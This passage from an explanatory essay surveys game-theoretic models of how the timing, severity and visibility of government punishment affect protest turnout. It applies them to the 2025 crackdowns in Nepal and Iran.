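A government that can arrest twenty people can still deter a crowd of eighty, so it has no reason to make arrests sooner, and people join because they know this. A government that can arrest only one person would lose its ability to deter after a handful had joined, so everybody expects it to act almost immediately. Doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the number of people the government can arrest. If everybody instead chooses at the same moment, being able to arrest more people can only help the government.

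The conclusion holds only if the crackdown does nothing but punish people. If it might also break up the movement, for example by removing its leaders or seizing its money, a government with large enough forces will crack down on the first protester, and nobody will join. Larger government forces can therefore allow larger protests up to a point and then prevent protests altogether.

The government must also gain something from punishing people. If each arrest did it more harm than good, and arrests couldn't stop the movement, it would always prefer to delay them, so its threat wouldn't be credible. Jehiel and Leduc suggest that a fixed budget set aside for arrests may deter people better than paying for each arrest with no limit on the number.

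Being able to punish people on separate occasions matters more than being able to punish many at once. In another version of the model, the government picks one participant at random each time it acts. With the same payoffs, a government that can do this four times deters everyone, whereas one that must make all ten arrests together may face a protest of 44 people. Jehiel and Leduc expect democracies to be closer to the second case, because repression does them more political damage. They see this as consistent with Cantoni and colleagues' evidence that movements end sooner in autocracies.

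Everyone also joins, no matter how many arrests the government could make, if people can join much faster than it can respond, because punishment is then spread over many participants by the time it arrives. The extreme case is a letter published with all its names at once.

### When nobody can see the size of the crowd

In the models so far, everyone knows how many people have joined. Jehiel and Leduc show that uncertainty about numbers can lead to the government's downfall, even though opponents who can't see one another may think they are alone.

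Suppose a 45th person has just joined the protest. The government knows its exact size, but other people have only a rough indication. If everyone knew the size, the government would strike at once. Their uncertainty tempts it to wait, because the next person may think that only 44 have joined and stay home. A crackdown would remove all doubt, since everyone would see that the government had used its only chance to strike.

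But people can foresee this hesitation, which gives the 45th a reason to take the risk. The 46th may join too, not knowing whether the movement has already passed the size at which the threat stops working. Sooner or later people conclude that it probably has. The government then cracks down, too late to deter anyone, and everyone who comes afterwards joins. If the government and the protesters are patient enough, the population is large, and the government gets little satisfaction from punishing people, almost everyone may end up taking part.

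The government would do better if people could see that the movement was still small enough to punish. It would need an independent source to publish the count, because it would have a reason to understate the number in its own announcements. But this is only one possible equilibrium, so hiding the size of a protest doesn't always have to backfire.

### Punishments that cost the punisher

Harsher punishment can also lead people to protest by making a government more likely to give in. In the model by de Mesquita and colleagues, people can protest safely only if there are enough of them that the government would rather concede than punish them. A harsher punishment may do more harm to the government as well as to the people it punishes.

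For example, suppose a hundred people might protest, and the government would lose 600 by giving in and 10 for each protester it punished. It would then punish a crowd of up to sixty and give in to a larger one. If people think every turnout from 1 to 100 is equally likely, as in a global game, a protester has a 60% chance of being punished. With a penalty of 50, the expected loss is 30.

Now the government adopts a harsher penalty, under which a punished protester loses 75. The penalty costs the government 20, perhaps because it has to build prisons or loses foreign aid, so it will give in to any crowd larger than thirty. A protester's chance of punishment falls to 30% and the expected loss to 22.5, so the harsher penalty makes protest more attractive. If the government's cost had risen only to 11, it would have punished crowds of up to 54, and the expected loss would have risen to about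 40.

De Mesquita and colleagues identify three things that determine which effect is stronger. The first is how quickly the government's costs rise with the severity and scale of repression, as in this example. The second is whether participants receive rewards that nobody else gets. The third is whether there is "focal optimism", roughly a shared tendency to expect the more hopeful outcome.

In this model, a government may prefer a milder punishment because people know the government would use it. The EPA's use of paid leave in 2025 may be an example, since a threat to dismiss every named signer might have been harder to believe.

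### Punishment that nobody sees

An announced order works only if it is public, because Baker has to know that the employer would punish Adams. Governments also punish in secret, for a different purpose. Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025), in *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, model a government that faces a group of activists. If the activists organize, the government can give in, repress them openly, or repress them secretly at some extra cost. Members of the public then decide whether to protest, without being sure whether any activists have organized.

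In this model, a protest succeeds only if organized activists are behind it, so people who see repression learn that a movement exists. Seeing it can also affect whether they think the activists' success would benefit them. If people see no repression, there may be no movement to join, or the government may have hidden its repression to keep them from learning that there is one.

This makes repression hard to measure. Suppose a government represses six groups openly and four secretly each year. Hiding repression then becomes easier, and the government represses three openly and twelve secretly. Outside observers see repression fall by half, although the total has risen from ten groups to fifteen. Titova and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in the records of Brazil's National Truth Commission, where revealed and concealed repression under the military regime were negatively correlated.

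Successful threats also leave no punishments to record. An employer that deters everyone by announcing the order in which it would punish them punishes nobody, and neither does Jehiel and Leduc's government while its threat still works. Both would look tolerant in a count of punishments. A low number of recorded punishments in a quiet country is therefore weak evidence that people there have little to fear.

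Titova and colleagues try to estimate total repression, both open and hidden, by combining observed repression with surveys of what the public thinks of the activists. They applied the method to Russia for each month from 2020 to 2025. Open repression rose over the period, as other indices also show, but their estimate of total repression stayed close to its maximum. This suggests the government hid more of its repression in the earlier years, particularly before it invaded Ukraine. The estimate depends on the model correctly describing how governments choose between open and hidden repression, and on Russians answering surveys honestly. The researchers present it as a proof of concept.

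### Nepal and Iran

Two recent crackdowns had opposite results. In Nepal, young people protested on September 8, 2025, against corruption and a government ban on most major social media platforms. Police fired on them, and 19 people died that day. The government lifted the ban that night, but crowds defied a curfew the next day and set fire to the parliament building. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned.

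Nepal's crackdown only superficially resembles the failed crackdown in Jehiel and Leduc's model, after which everyone joins. The police opened fire on the first day of mass protest, whereas a government in the model would have waited. People in the model also join because the government can't repeat the crackdown, but Nepal's government still had its police and army, and protesters had no guarantee that the shooting wouldn't resume. Anger at the killings is a more natural explanation. The model leaves it out, because it assumes that punishing one person doesn't make protest more valuable to anyone else. De Mesquita and colleagues' model accounts for another part of what happened, since a government in it may give in when continuing to punish people becomes worse for it than conceding.

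Iran's government waited longer to use its heaviest force. Shopkeepers in Tehran began protesting on December 28, 2025, as the currency collapsed, and the protests spread across the country. Security forces killed some protesters in the first days, but they did most of the killing on January 8 and 9, after crowds had grown much larger. The authorities shut down the internet, and security forces killed thousands of people. The government counted a little over 3,100 dead, and human rights groups gave higher figures. The mass protests then largely stopped.

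The delay resembles that of a government that waits until its threat is about to stop working. The outcome fits only the version of the model in which force can also end the movement. Numbers gave the crowds little protection, perhaps because a government prepared to shoot people in many cities at once can punish far more of them than one that has to arrest and imprison them. And because the penalty was death, even a small risk to each person could have kept people at home.

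The internet shutdown made it harder for Iranians to see how many others were protesting. In Jehiel and Leduc's model, such uncertainty can help a movement grow, but any such effect here was too weak to save the movement. A shutdown also stops people from agreeing on where to meet, which nearly always reduces protest in Little's model. The shutdown also hid much of the killing while it was happening. The government later acknowledged thousands of deaths but blamed terrorists for the violence. A government that wanted the public to see the protesters as dangerous would reveal repression in this way. Estimates of the number killed differ by thousands, so Iranians deciding whether to protest again can't know how great the risk was last time.
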